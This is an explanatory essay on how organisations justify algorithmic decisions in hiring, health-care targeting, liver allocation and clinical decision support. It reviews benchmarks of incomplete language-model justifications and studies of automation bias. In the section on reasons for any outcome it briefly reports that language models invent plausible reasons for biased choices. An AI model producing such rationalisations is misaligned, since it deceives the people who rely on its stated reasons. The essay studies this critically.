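> You scored 29, and we interview applicants who score at least 30. You lost six points for a six-month career gap. The job is to run a payroll, and we count career gaps because payroll rules change every year and people who have been away from the work tend to make more mistakes at first. We base this on the error records of the 212 payroll staff we have hired since 2021. Those who joined us after a gap made more errors in their first three months, and longer gaps went with more errors. We do not deduct points for parental leave or illness. Your application gave no reason for your gap. If either applies, you can write to us by 15 March and we will score you again. Maria Lindt, our head of recruitment, chose these criteria and is responsible for this decision.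 Her telephone number is below.

The first paragraph describes the criterion and how the applicant fell short of it, which is all an ordinary explanation includes. The others cover why the criterion is relevant to the job, what evidence supports it, which exceptions the employer considered and who is responsible for the decision. If the applicant was on maternity leave, she can use the exception in the fourth paragraph to get an interview without disputing the formula.

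If she was travelling, she can challenge the second paragraph. The employer penalises gaps because knowledge goes out of date, but it also gave her a test, and she scored 9 against an average of 8. If the test covers current payroll rules, her knowledge is up to date and the reason for the deduction does not apply to her. A SHAP chart could not have prompted this objection, because it would show that the gap lowered her score but not what the employer took the gap to indicate.

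An employer that tried to write this letter might discover that it had no error records, or that nobody had thought about parental leave. Kolarova and Schmude hope for this effect on organisations. The software could not supply the missing parts. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that the only justification a system trained by rewarding it for good results can itself provide is "it maximized the reward". The people who chose what to reward have to supply the reasons.

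The letter also has drawbacks. Applicants who know the exceptions can claim an illness they never had, so the employer has to check. The evidence is also incomplete, because the employer has no error records for the people it turned away, and the letter doesn't mention this.

### Writing and checking a justification

Lawyers have long had methods for setting out reasons so that others can test them, and computer scientists have turned some into programs. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) surveys the main ones. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts: a claim, the facts behind it, a rule that leads from the facts to the claim, support for that rule, the exceptions, and a qualifier stating how certain the claim is. The employer's letter has all of these except the qualifier.

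A program can store norms as rules with priorities. A past court case, for instance, becomes one rule that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant, and a third that determines which takes priority when both apply. To justify a new decision, the program cites the rules that led to it.

Other programs store arguments and record which ones attack which. One simple version accepts every argument that nobody has attacked, strikes out whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. For example, the employer might argue that the applicant's knowledge is out of date, and she might object by citing her test mark. If the employer has no answer, the program rejects the reason for the deduction. If the employer replies that the test covers only software and not tax rules, the program strikes out her objection and accepts the original reason again. The program shows where the two sides disagree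 and who has to answer next, but it cannot check whether the test really leaves out tax rules.

Henin and Le Métayer built a framework called Algocate in which, as Tajouri and colleagues describe it, a person disputing a decision questions the system and receives answers suited to her case. Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues disagree, because reasons can persuade people without citing one. But citing a norm makes a justification easier to check, since a third party can look up a law and see whether the decision complies with it.

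When the norms are written rules, some of the checking can be automated. Arunkumar turned benefit rules into programs to test whether explanations gave people usable advice, and also asked three language models to grade the explanations. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to between 84 and 89 percent of the explanations, and their marks barely separated those that would have helped from those that would not. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model could nearly always tell them apart. Graders, whether human or machine, seem to need a more specific question than whether the reasons are correct.

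Arunkumar also used a program to work out every reason for the refusal from the rules, then gave those reasons to three small models. The models' explanations passed the recourse test 95 percent of the time on average. Górski plans a similar system for credit, in which a language model would word the justification and logical rules written by experts would keep it accurate.

A justification can also cite a true rule and leave out something important. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that fails because the policy doesn't cover the loss. The claimant also missed a deadline, but had a valid waiver. One answer rejects the claim because of the missed deadline and ignores the waiver. The verdict is right, but the reason given would lead a claimant who produced the waiver to think she had won.

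To measure how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues gave six language models 904 problems about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. They collected 86,784 answers and compared the reasoning in each with a reference list of what it had to establish. A complete justification passes five checks:

- It applies the right rules to each condition.
- It judges every required condition correctly, including any that the facts leave open.
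- It supports those judgments with evidence from the case.
- It combines them as the rules prescribe.
- It reaches the right decision.

On average, 40.2 percent of the correct answers had incomplete justifications, ranging from 24.8 percent for the best model to 76.7 percent for the worst. Of the incomplete justifications, 35.9 percent failed at least two of the four checks on reasoning. Existing automatic graders were poor at detecting these gaps. Given one complete and one incomplete justification, both with the right answer, the best of 18 graders chose the complete one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A grader that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task reached 69 percent.

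The 40 percent figure partly reflects a strict standard. The benchmark marks an answer as incomplete if it omits any required condition, although a lawyer might reasonably stop after finding that a claim fails for lack of cover. An explanation can also be useful without being complete. Arunkumar found that 23 percent of the explanations that offered real recourse were incomplete. A complete explanation, meanwhile, offers a person no recourse if it lists only facts she cannot change.

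All these checks take the rules as given. They could show that the employer applied its deduction for career gaps correctly, considered the exceptions and added up the score, but not that the deduction is fair. Babic and colleagues doubt that software should settle such questions, because facts alone do not determine which ethical principle should take priority.

### When the norms run out

Written norms rarely cover every case. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, they can fail because no existing rule applies to a new situation, or because two rules conflict and nothing determines which takes precedence. A program could settle conflicts by ranking the values behind the rules, but courts and legislatures change their rankings over time.

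Tajouri and colleagues illustrate Henin and Le Métayer's approach with an invented dialogue that shows how a gap in a justification can go unnoticed. A bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45 percent of her income. She replies that she has just started a permanent job that pays more. The bank answers that it must apply the same limit to everyone. But she was questioning which income the bank should use, not the limit, and the bank could apply the same limit to everyone with either her old income or her new one.

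Defenders of justification can reply that courts often face gaps in the rules and still give reasons. A judge who finds no rule that applies says so, makes a choice, and explains it so that a higher court can review it. A bank could likewise tell the applicant that its policy doesn't cover recent job changes, that a named manager decided to use last year's income, and why. This is a good reply, but it limits how much of the work software can do. Górski's proposed logical layer would cover the most common cases, but disputes are more likely to arise in uncommon ones.

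### The system or the single case?

Huang and Grote ask organisations to justify their use of a model as a whole, while Dishaw asks for the reasons behind each decision.

Huang and Grote's view suits large systems. A department that receives a thousand complaints cannot write a separate justification for each, and the reasons for counting grades are the same for everyone. But a good justification for using a system can still leave an individual's complaint unanswered. Yaojun, the patient in their own example, has a blood condition that makes the usual link between diet and fatigue irrelevant. He could agree that the hospital was right to adopt its model and still know that the model was wrong about him. Huang and Grote can reply that he should contest the prediction, and they treat contesting a prediction as separate from justifying it. That works if he knows what assumptions the prediction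 relied on, and a justification that addresses his case is one way to tell him.

Dishaw's view has the opposite weakness, because an organisation can give reasons for each decision even when the pattern of its decisions is indefensible. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, notices that this has favoured white patients, and switches to treating the poorest first. Each choice has a respectable reason, and the final totals may be balanced by race. But the hospital must also justify changing the rule halfway through, and no letter to a single patient would contain that justification.

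Kolarova and Schmude distinguish *global* justifications, which defend the system, from *local* ones, which defend one outcome. An organisation can provide both. In the employer's letter, the reason for counting gaps is global, and the employer could publish it once for all applicants. The paragraph on exceptions is local and needs someone to look at her application.

How much justification to give for an individual decision depends on what is at stake. Babic and colleagues think nobody needs reasons for each prediction in high-speed financial trading, whereas someone refused scarce medical care may have a right to them. For decisions in between, they suggest giving reasons on request, as an appeal system does. Hiring decisions probably belong in this middle group, though applicants would need to know they could ask.

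### Reasons for any outcome

People can find respectable reasons for almost any decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects everyone who lives outside one wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, but it may be using that reason to hide a wish to keep out poorer or minority applicants. Kolarova and Schmude accept that an organisation can tune a justification to satisfy its readers while the system discriminates. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that some justifications serve only to placate people and suppress criticism. Experiments covered in a later section, in which language models invent reasons for biased choices, suggest that software can make such reasons easy to produce.

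Babic and colleagues reply that even a false justification commits the decision maker to a claim that others can test. If a hospital says it treats the sickest patients first, outsiders know which records to ask for. An organisation commits itself further if it publishes its criteria and exceptions before it sees any applications, because it then can't choose its reasons to fit the results.

This reply works only if someone tests the stated reason. If the company favours nearby residents, as it claims, it should also interview people who live just as close in a poorer district. If it turns them away, the stated reason is false or at least incomplete. A rejected applicant sees only her own letter, so an auditor or a court with access to the company's records and the rule its software actually applied would have to make the comparison.

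## Which value judgements does a decision contain, and how can they be stated?

The letter to the payroll applicant includes a reason for deducting points for career gaps, but none for setting the pass mark at 30. She would have had an interview if the pass mark had been 28. Someone chose the pass mark, and someone also decided that a good employee is one who makes few payroll errors.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that nobody can remove value judgements from a system that guides serious decisions. In Kasirzadeh's example, an algorithm recommends that a company reject Nora, a competent job applicant. The recommendation depends on which past CVs the developers used for training, how the model learned from them, and which facts about Nora it takes into account. Most explanation methods start with the finished model and the entries in Nora's file, after the developers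 have made these choices.

### Which mistake is worse?

Suppose a model gives an accurate probability *p* that a patient will develop sepsis, and a hospital has to decide whether to treat her now. If it treats her and she would not have developed sepsis, that is a false alarm. The harm, C_FP, includes unnecessary antibiotics and the loss of staff time that other patients needed. If it waits and she develops sepsis, that is a missed case, and C_FN is the harm of treating her late instead of early.

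Treating her is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the hospital doesn't have to put a number on either one.

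Two hospitals may use the same model and agree on all the medical questions but still set different thresholds for treatment. If the first judges a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. If the second judges it four times as bad, its threshold is 0.20. The first hospital would treat a patient with a 15 percent chance of sepsis, but the second would not. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, treating her has an expected harm of 0.85 at both hospitals, while waiting has an expected harm of 1.35 at the first and 0.60 at the second.

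A SHAP chart for this patient would look the same at both hospitals. If she develops sepsis at the second hospital and asks why nobody treated her, the answer is partly her pulse and blood results and partly that the hospital was willing to miss 15 cases among every 100 patients like her to spare the other 85 a treatment they didn't need.

Philosophers of science call the chance of error that people accept when they act on uncertain evidence *inductive risk*. Freiesleben and colleagues take the idea from Heather Douglas, who argues that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that setting a threshold is an ethical decision, and that people can object to the threshold even when a decision follows from it correctly. They mention software that schools use to detect cheating. Suppose a school thinks that accusing an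 honest student is 19 times as bad as missing a cheat. It should then accuse a student only if the probability of cheating is above 0.95, and a student accused at 0.70 has grounds to complain even if that probability is correct.

A hospital's alert threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if the hospital has never written down a ratio. Tuttle and colleagues found that the sepsis score gave about six false alarms for each true one, counted by hospital stay. If staff acted on every alert, the alerts would do more good than harm only if a missed case were more than six times as bad as a false alarm. If each prediction is counted separately, it would have to be more than 24 times as bad. Choosing between these counts also requires a judgement about how much harm a second or third false alarm does to the same patient.

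This ratio is harder to find in language models that give medical advice. When a chatbot tells someone to go to hospital or wait until morning, its advice implies a probability and a ratio but states neither. Researchers can estimate the ratio by describing the same patient many times with different stated risks and noting where the advice changes. If it changes at 10 percent, the implied ratio is nine to one. If it changes at a different risk for an older patient, this test alone would not show whether the reason is medical, such as how well she would tolerate the treatment, or whether the advice gives her life a different weight.

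### What does the system predict?

Developers make a value judgement when they choose what the model will predict, before any hospital sets a threshold. The best-known case comes from American health care, where many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the inputs, the scores, what the model was built to predict and what later happened to the patients.

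The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The model did not use race as an input.

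The manufacturer built the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. When patients get less care than they need, their care costs less, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate their needs.

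To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

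| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of model nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Someone comparing the models on accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered, because the figures in the first two columns differ by only a few points.

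Predicting costs made some sense, because part of the programme's purpose was to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading products by how well they predicted costs. If a health system had openly said "we help the patients who will cost us most", a cost model would at least have suited that aim. The problem was treating the cost score as a measure of need. Huang and Grote explain that developers can't measure something like need directly, so they have to predict an observable proxy, which can diverge from what they meant to measure.

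Counting chronic conditions has the same weakness in a milder form, because a condition appears on the record only once a doctor has diagnosed it. Hiring tools also have this weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these tools often predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which reflect the prejudices of the people who made them.

Doctors could enrol patients below the automatic cut-off, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If patients within each band of scores had been picked at random, the share would have been 18.3 percent, and if those with the worst predicted health had been picked, it would have been 26.9 percent.

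The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the measure of bias, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score, by 84 percent. In 2019 they hoped to include a further improved version in a future release.

### Whose losses count?

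Whoever uses the threshold formula has to choose whose losses to put into it. In hiring, a false alarm wastes an afternoon of the employer's time on interviewing someone unsuitable. A missed case is a good applicant turned away. If plenty of others applied, the employer loses little, though the applicant may miss out on a job.

Suppose the employer counts a wasted interview as a loss of 1 and its own loss from missing a good applicant also as 1. It should then interview anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of doing the job well. If it also counts the applicant's loss and puts the total at 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent. In practice, the employer may run out of interview slots before it reaches the threshold, and the value judgement is then how many slots to pay for. The care programme also used a fixed share, with 3 percent of patients qualifying automatically however ill the rest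 were.

Even with the right target and an agreed ratio, mistakes can fall more heavily on one group than another. Suppose a model flags patients for a disease, and in each of two groups, 60 percent of flagged patients and 10 percent of unflagged patients have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with the disease | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged | 60, of whom 36 have it | 20, of whom 12 have it |
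| Not flagged | 40, of whom 4 have it | 80, of whom 8 have it |
| Share of cases missed | 10% | 40% |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally strong evidence of illness in both groups, which sounds fair. But a sick person in group B is four times as likely to be missed as one in group A, and a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The hospital could catch more cases in group B by lowering the threshold there, but a flag would then be weaker evidence in group B than in group A.

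*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether people will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because its error rates differed by race. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant the same for people of every race. Other researchers then proved that a score can meet both standards only in special cases, such as when it makes no mistakes or when the predicted event is equally common in every group. An organisation therefore usually has to choose between the standards, and a person who is told only that the system "is fair to all groups" does not know which one it chose.

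### Which years count?

When one donor liver could save any of several patients, the hospital needs a ranking with a clear purpose, because a threshold can't settle who gets the liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the system that the UK introduced in 2018 to match livers to adults on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and within each centre to patients by estimated need. The new scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total.

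The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) introduces a patient guide that sets out the three goals the health service considered for allocating donor livers. Prioritising *need* would give livers to the sickest patients, so that as few as possible die waiting. Prioritising *utility* would give them to the patients expected to live longest after a transplant. The health service chose *benefit*, which favours the patients who gain the most extra life from a transplant. Every patient on the list needs a liver, but who would get one depends on the goal.

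The scheme's score measures benefit only over five years. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from the particular donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

Two invented patients show the effect. The older one would live one year without a transplant and 15 years with one. The younger one would live three years without it and 40 years with it. Over a lifetime, the older patient gains 14 years and the younger one 37. But within the five-year window, the older patient gains four years (five minus one) and the younger one gains two, so the older patient gets the liver.

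Real patients' scores follow a similar pattern. Attia and colleagues (2024) modelled the scores of 1,808 patients assessed by an Edinburgh transplant unit. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were about equally ill on standard measures. Their predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed (1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones), because the score counts no more than five years, or 1,826 days, and both groups were close to that limit. Nearly all the difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap may come from flaws in the waiting-list data.

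PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The formula ranks patients as if a young patient's sixth year were worth nothing, but if this explanation is right, nobody may ever have decided that it was.

The five-year limit can be defended. The charities accept that fewer people have died waiting under the scheme, and predictions over 20 years would be less reliable than predictions over five. Choosing a longer window would also be a value judgement, because it would send more livers to younger patients, and older patients could reasonably ask why that is fairer.

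The score also leaves out how people live while they wait. One patient who waited more than three years told charities, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Two patients with the same predicted survival get the same credit for it, even if one can work and the other can't leave the sofa.

The scheme is now changing. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, but the charities were still objecting to the five-year limit in April 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to a draft of the official review, reports that the draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. This would replace the scheme's goal as well as its five-year window. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*,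 announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation. According to PSC Support, earlier changes agreed by the scheme's advisers had still not been made after more than five years.

### Ways to state a value judgement

By Lazar's argument about legitimate power, public bodies would have to make their value judgements explicit. They can do this in several ways, for different readers.

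Huang and Grote suggest *model cards*, short documents that accompany a model and set out its performance and the value judgements in its design. The manufacturer of the care-programme software could have stated on a card that the model predicts next year's costs as a stand-in for need. A hospital buying the software might then have asked whether costs matched need for all its patients. But few patients would read the card, and a vendor can't include a hospital's threshold, because the hospital chooses it later.

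A hospital could publish how it weighs missed cases against false alarms, for example "We treat a missed case of sepsis as nine times as bad as a false alarm." This is short enough to remember, and a clinician or patient can disagree with it. People can also check it against the alarm threshold. A nine-to-one ratio implies sounding the alarm at a predicted risk of 0.10, so if the hospital sounds it only above 0.20, either the statement or the threshold is wrong. The drawback is that the ratio looks more exact than the judgement behind it. A hospital that set its threshold by how many alarms its nurses could handle would have to make up a ratio afterwards. It would do better to publish how many false alarms there are for each true one and how many cases the system misses.

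Patients need something simpler. A cancer screening service might write:

> We ask people back for a second test if their scan suggests more than a 2 in 100 chance of cancer. We set the level this low because we think missing a cancer is much worse than doing a test that turns out to be unnecessary. Most people we ask back do not have cancer.

The patient can understand the letter without knowing that a threshold of 2 percent implies a ratio of 49 to 1. People who are not asked back also need a letter, because some will have a risk just under 2 percent and may take silence as an all-clear.

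Adding value judgements to an explanation makes it longer, and patients and applicants may already get more information than they can use. Length is only part of the difficulty, as the British Liver Trust's guide for patients shows. The Trust fits the three goals, with points for and against each, into one small table, and says plainly that the score compares people's chances over five years. But none of the points mentions age. A 30-year-old could understand every line and still not realise that the five-year limit lowers her place on the list. One more sentence could have told her, and it would probably have mattered more to her than the rest of the page.

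An organisation without room to explain every value judgement should start with those that change who gets what, and say who loses by them. To identify them, it has to run the system with a different target, threshold or time limit and see whose results change. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with three targets, and a hospital could do the same with its own records.

Disclosure can also shift responsibility to the people who receive it. A hospital that has told patients its ratio might later say that they knew the risk and did not object. How fair that is depends on whether the patients had a choice. A woman who fears a missed cancer more than an unnecessary test could ask the screening service for a second test at 1 in 100, and if the service can provide one, the judgement is properly hers. A liver patient cannot choose her own time limit, because moving her up the list moves someone else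 down.

For liver patients, knowing the rule is useful mainly if they can appeal or get the rule changed. PSC Support says that patients must be able to see and understand their scores before an appeals process can work. With the proposed calculator, a 30-year-old patient could enter an age of 60 under the present formula and see how her score changes. She would then know what to ask, but someone from the scheme would have to explain why only five years count.

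## Do explanations help clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Hospitals that use prediction software usually leave the final decision to a clinician, partly so that someone can overrule the software when it is wrong. Dozens of experiments have tested whether explanations help clinicians do this, and the explanations have helped less than expected. The expectation was that a clinician who can see why a model suspects pneumonia should be able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

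### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* measures the value of an explanation as the average payoff of people's decisions when they see the prediction and the explanation, minus the average payoff when they see only the prediction. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease. A biopsy that finds the disease has a payoff of 1, and one that finds nothing has a payoff of 0. Skipping the biopsy has a fixed payoff in between, such as 0.5.

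Suppose 40 out of 100 patients have the disease. Doctors who see only the predictions do 40 biopsies and find the disease in 30 patients. Their total payoff is 30 + (60 × 0.5) = 60, or 0.60 per patient. Doctors who also see explanations do 40 biopsies and find the disease in 34 patients, for a payoff of 0.64 per patient, so the explanations are worth 0.04 per patient. If they had found only 28 cases, their payoff would have been 0.58 and the explanations would have been worth −0.02. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the doctors liked the explanations or felt they understood them.

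The paper proves that an explanation can't help a perfect reasoner who already has the patient's data and the prediction, because it adds no facts about the patient. It can help only someone who would otherwise overlook or misuse part of that information. How much it could help depends on the task, and researchers can estimate this before showing anyone an explanation. For the biopsy decision, the paper used real chest X-rays and hospital records to estimate that ideal use of the data would raise the payoff by about 0.12 per patient compared with treating everyone alike.

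The paper also reanalysed two experiments from outside medicine. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the software's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words influenced the software. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out, and changed their accuracy by at most about 2 points in either direction.

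Most clinical experiments measure accuracy rather than the benefits and harms of the resulting decisions. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few hospitals would accept for sepsis. An explanation that helps doctors catch a few more dangerous cases could therefore be more valuable than a small gain in accuracy suggests.

### Highlights outside the lungs

The University of Michigan ran one of the largest clinical tests between April 2022 and January 2023, with 457 clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read short written cases about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0 percent of the time without software. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when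 it came with explanations.

Three of the vignettes used a deliberately biased model. One version predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older (OR Manager, 2023). Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with explanations having any effect from a benefit of about 7 points to a harm of nearly 3.

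The explanations were highlights on the X-ray that faithfully marked the areas with the most influence on the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the highlights lay outside the lungs and the patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

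One likely reason is that a highlight shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. Clinicians had to work out that the bones revealed the patient's age and that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Even then, they would know only that the prediction had a poor basis, and would still have to diagnose the patient themselves. Clinicians who spotted the problem and ignored the model should have scored about 73 percent, as they did without it. With explanations, clinicians averaged about 64 percent, so the highlights recovered only around a fifth of the accuracy lost by using the model. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on signs of age" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

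### Too much reliance and too little

The Michigan results are an example of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review also covers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

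Automation bias can persist after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

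Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. It also tested the effect of wrong advice, not explanations. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), those who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for its answer to each case scored 7.6 points higher.

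A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) checked for this by generating suggestions in some consultations but hiding them from the doctor. Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore have greatly overestimated the problem.

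Clinicians can also rely on software too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 percent). When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 percent) and switched to the wrong one in the other 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers in some 5,350 judgements, or about 1 percent. If an explanation had only made these dermatologists more sceptical of all advice, they would probably have done worse.

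### What the explanation adds

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who see only the advice with clinicians who also see the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the software's prediction, and 88.5 percent when highlights on the scan explained the prediction. The improvement from adding the highlights was not statistically significant.

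Dermatologists gained more from explanations in their own professional terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists were each asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The software's explanations named features that dermatologists use to make this distinction and marked where they appeared. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with the prediction alone to 82.7 percent with the explanation. The increase was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

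Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked alone, and three groups had help from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The model gave one group a brief diagnosis, another a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

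The data only partly support that conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong answers. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when it came with the reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent of the time when it came as a brief diagnosis. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit, though this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the reasoning. It may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct answers.

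The list of five diagnoses made overreliance worse. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing options makes people less likely to think of others.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of recommended insulin doses with eight clinicians and 40 cases. Each explanation listed the ten facts about the patient that had most affected the recommendation. The clinicians' doses differed from those chosen by an expert panel by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with both the dose and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without help to 7.8 with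 the dose and 8.5 with both.

The table compares the results with and without explanations.

| Task | Clinicians | Advice alone | Advice and explanation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 457 | 61.7% correct | 63.9% correct | No |
| Brain scans | 35 | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct | No |
| Skin lesions | 76 | 79.9% correct | 82.7% correct | Yes |
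| Radiology cases, brief diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning | 101 | 5.0 points better than no advice | 12.2 points better than no advice | Yes, but not on matched cases |
| Insulin doses | 8 | 81.9% close to the experts' dose | 84.8% close to the experts' dose | No |

Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in every row of the table, so explanations may have some effect. But in the studies of brain scans, skin lesions and insulin, the explanation came in the last round, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions.

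### Bad reasons for good advice

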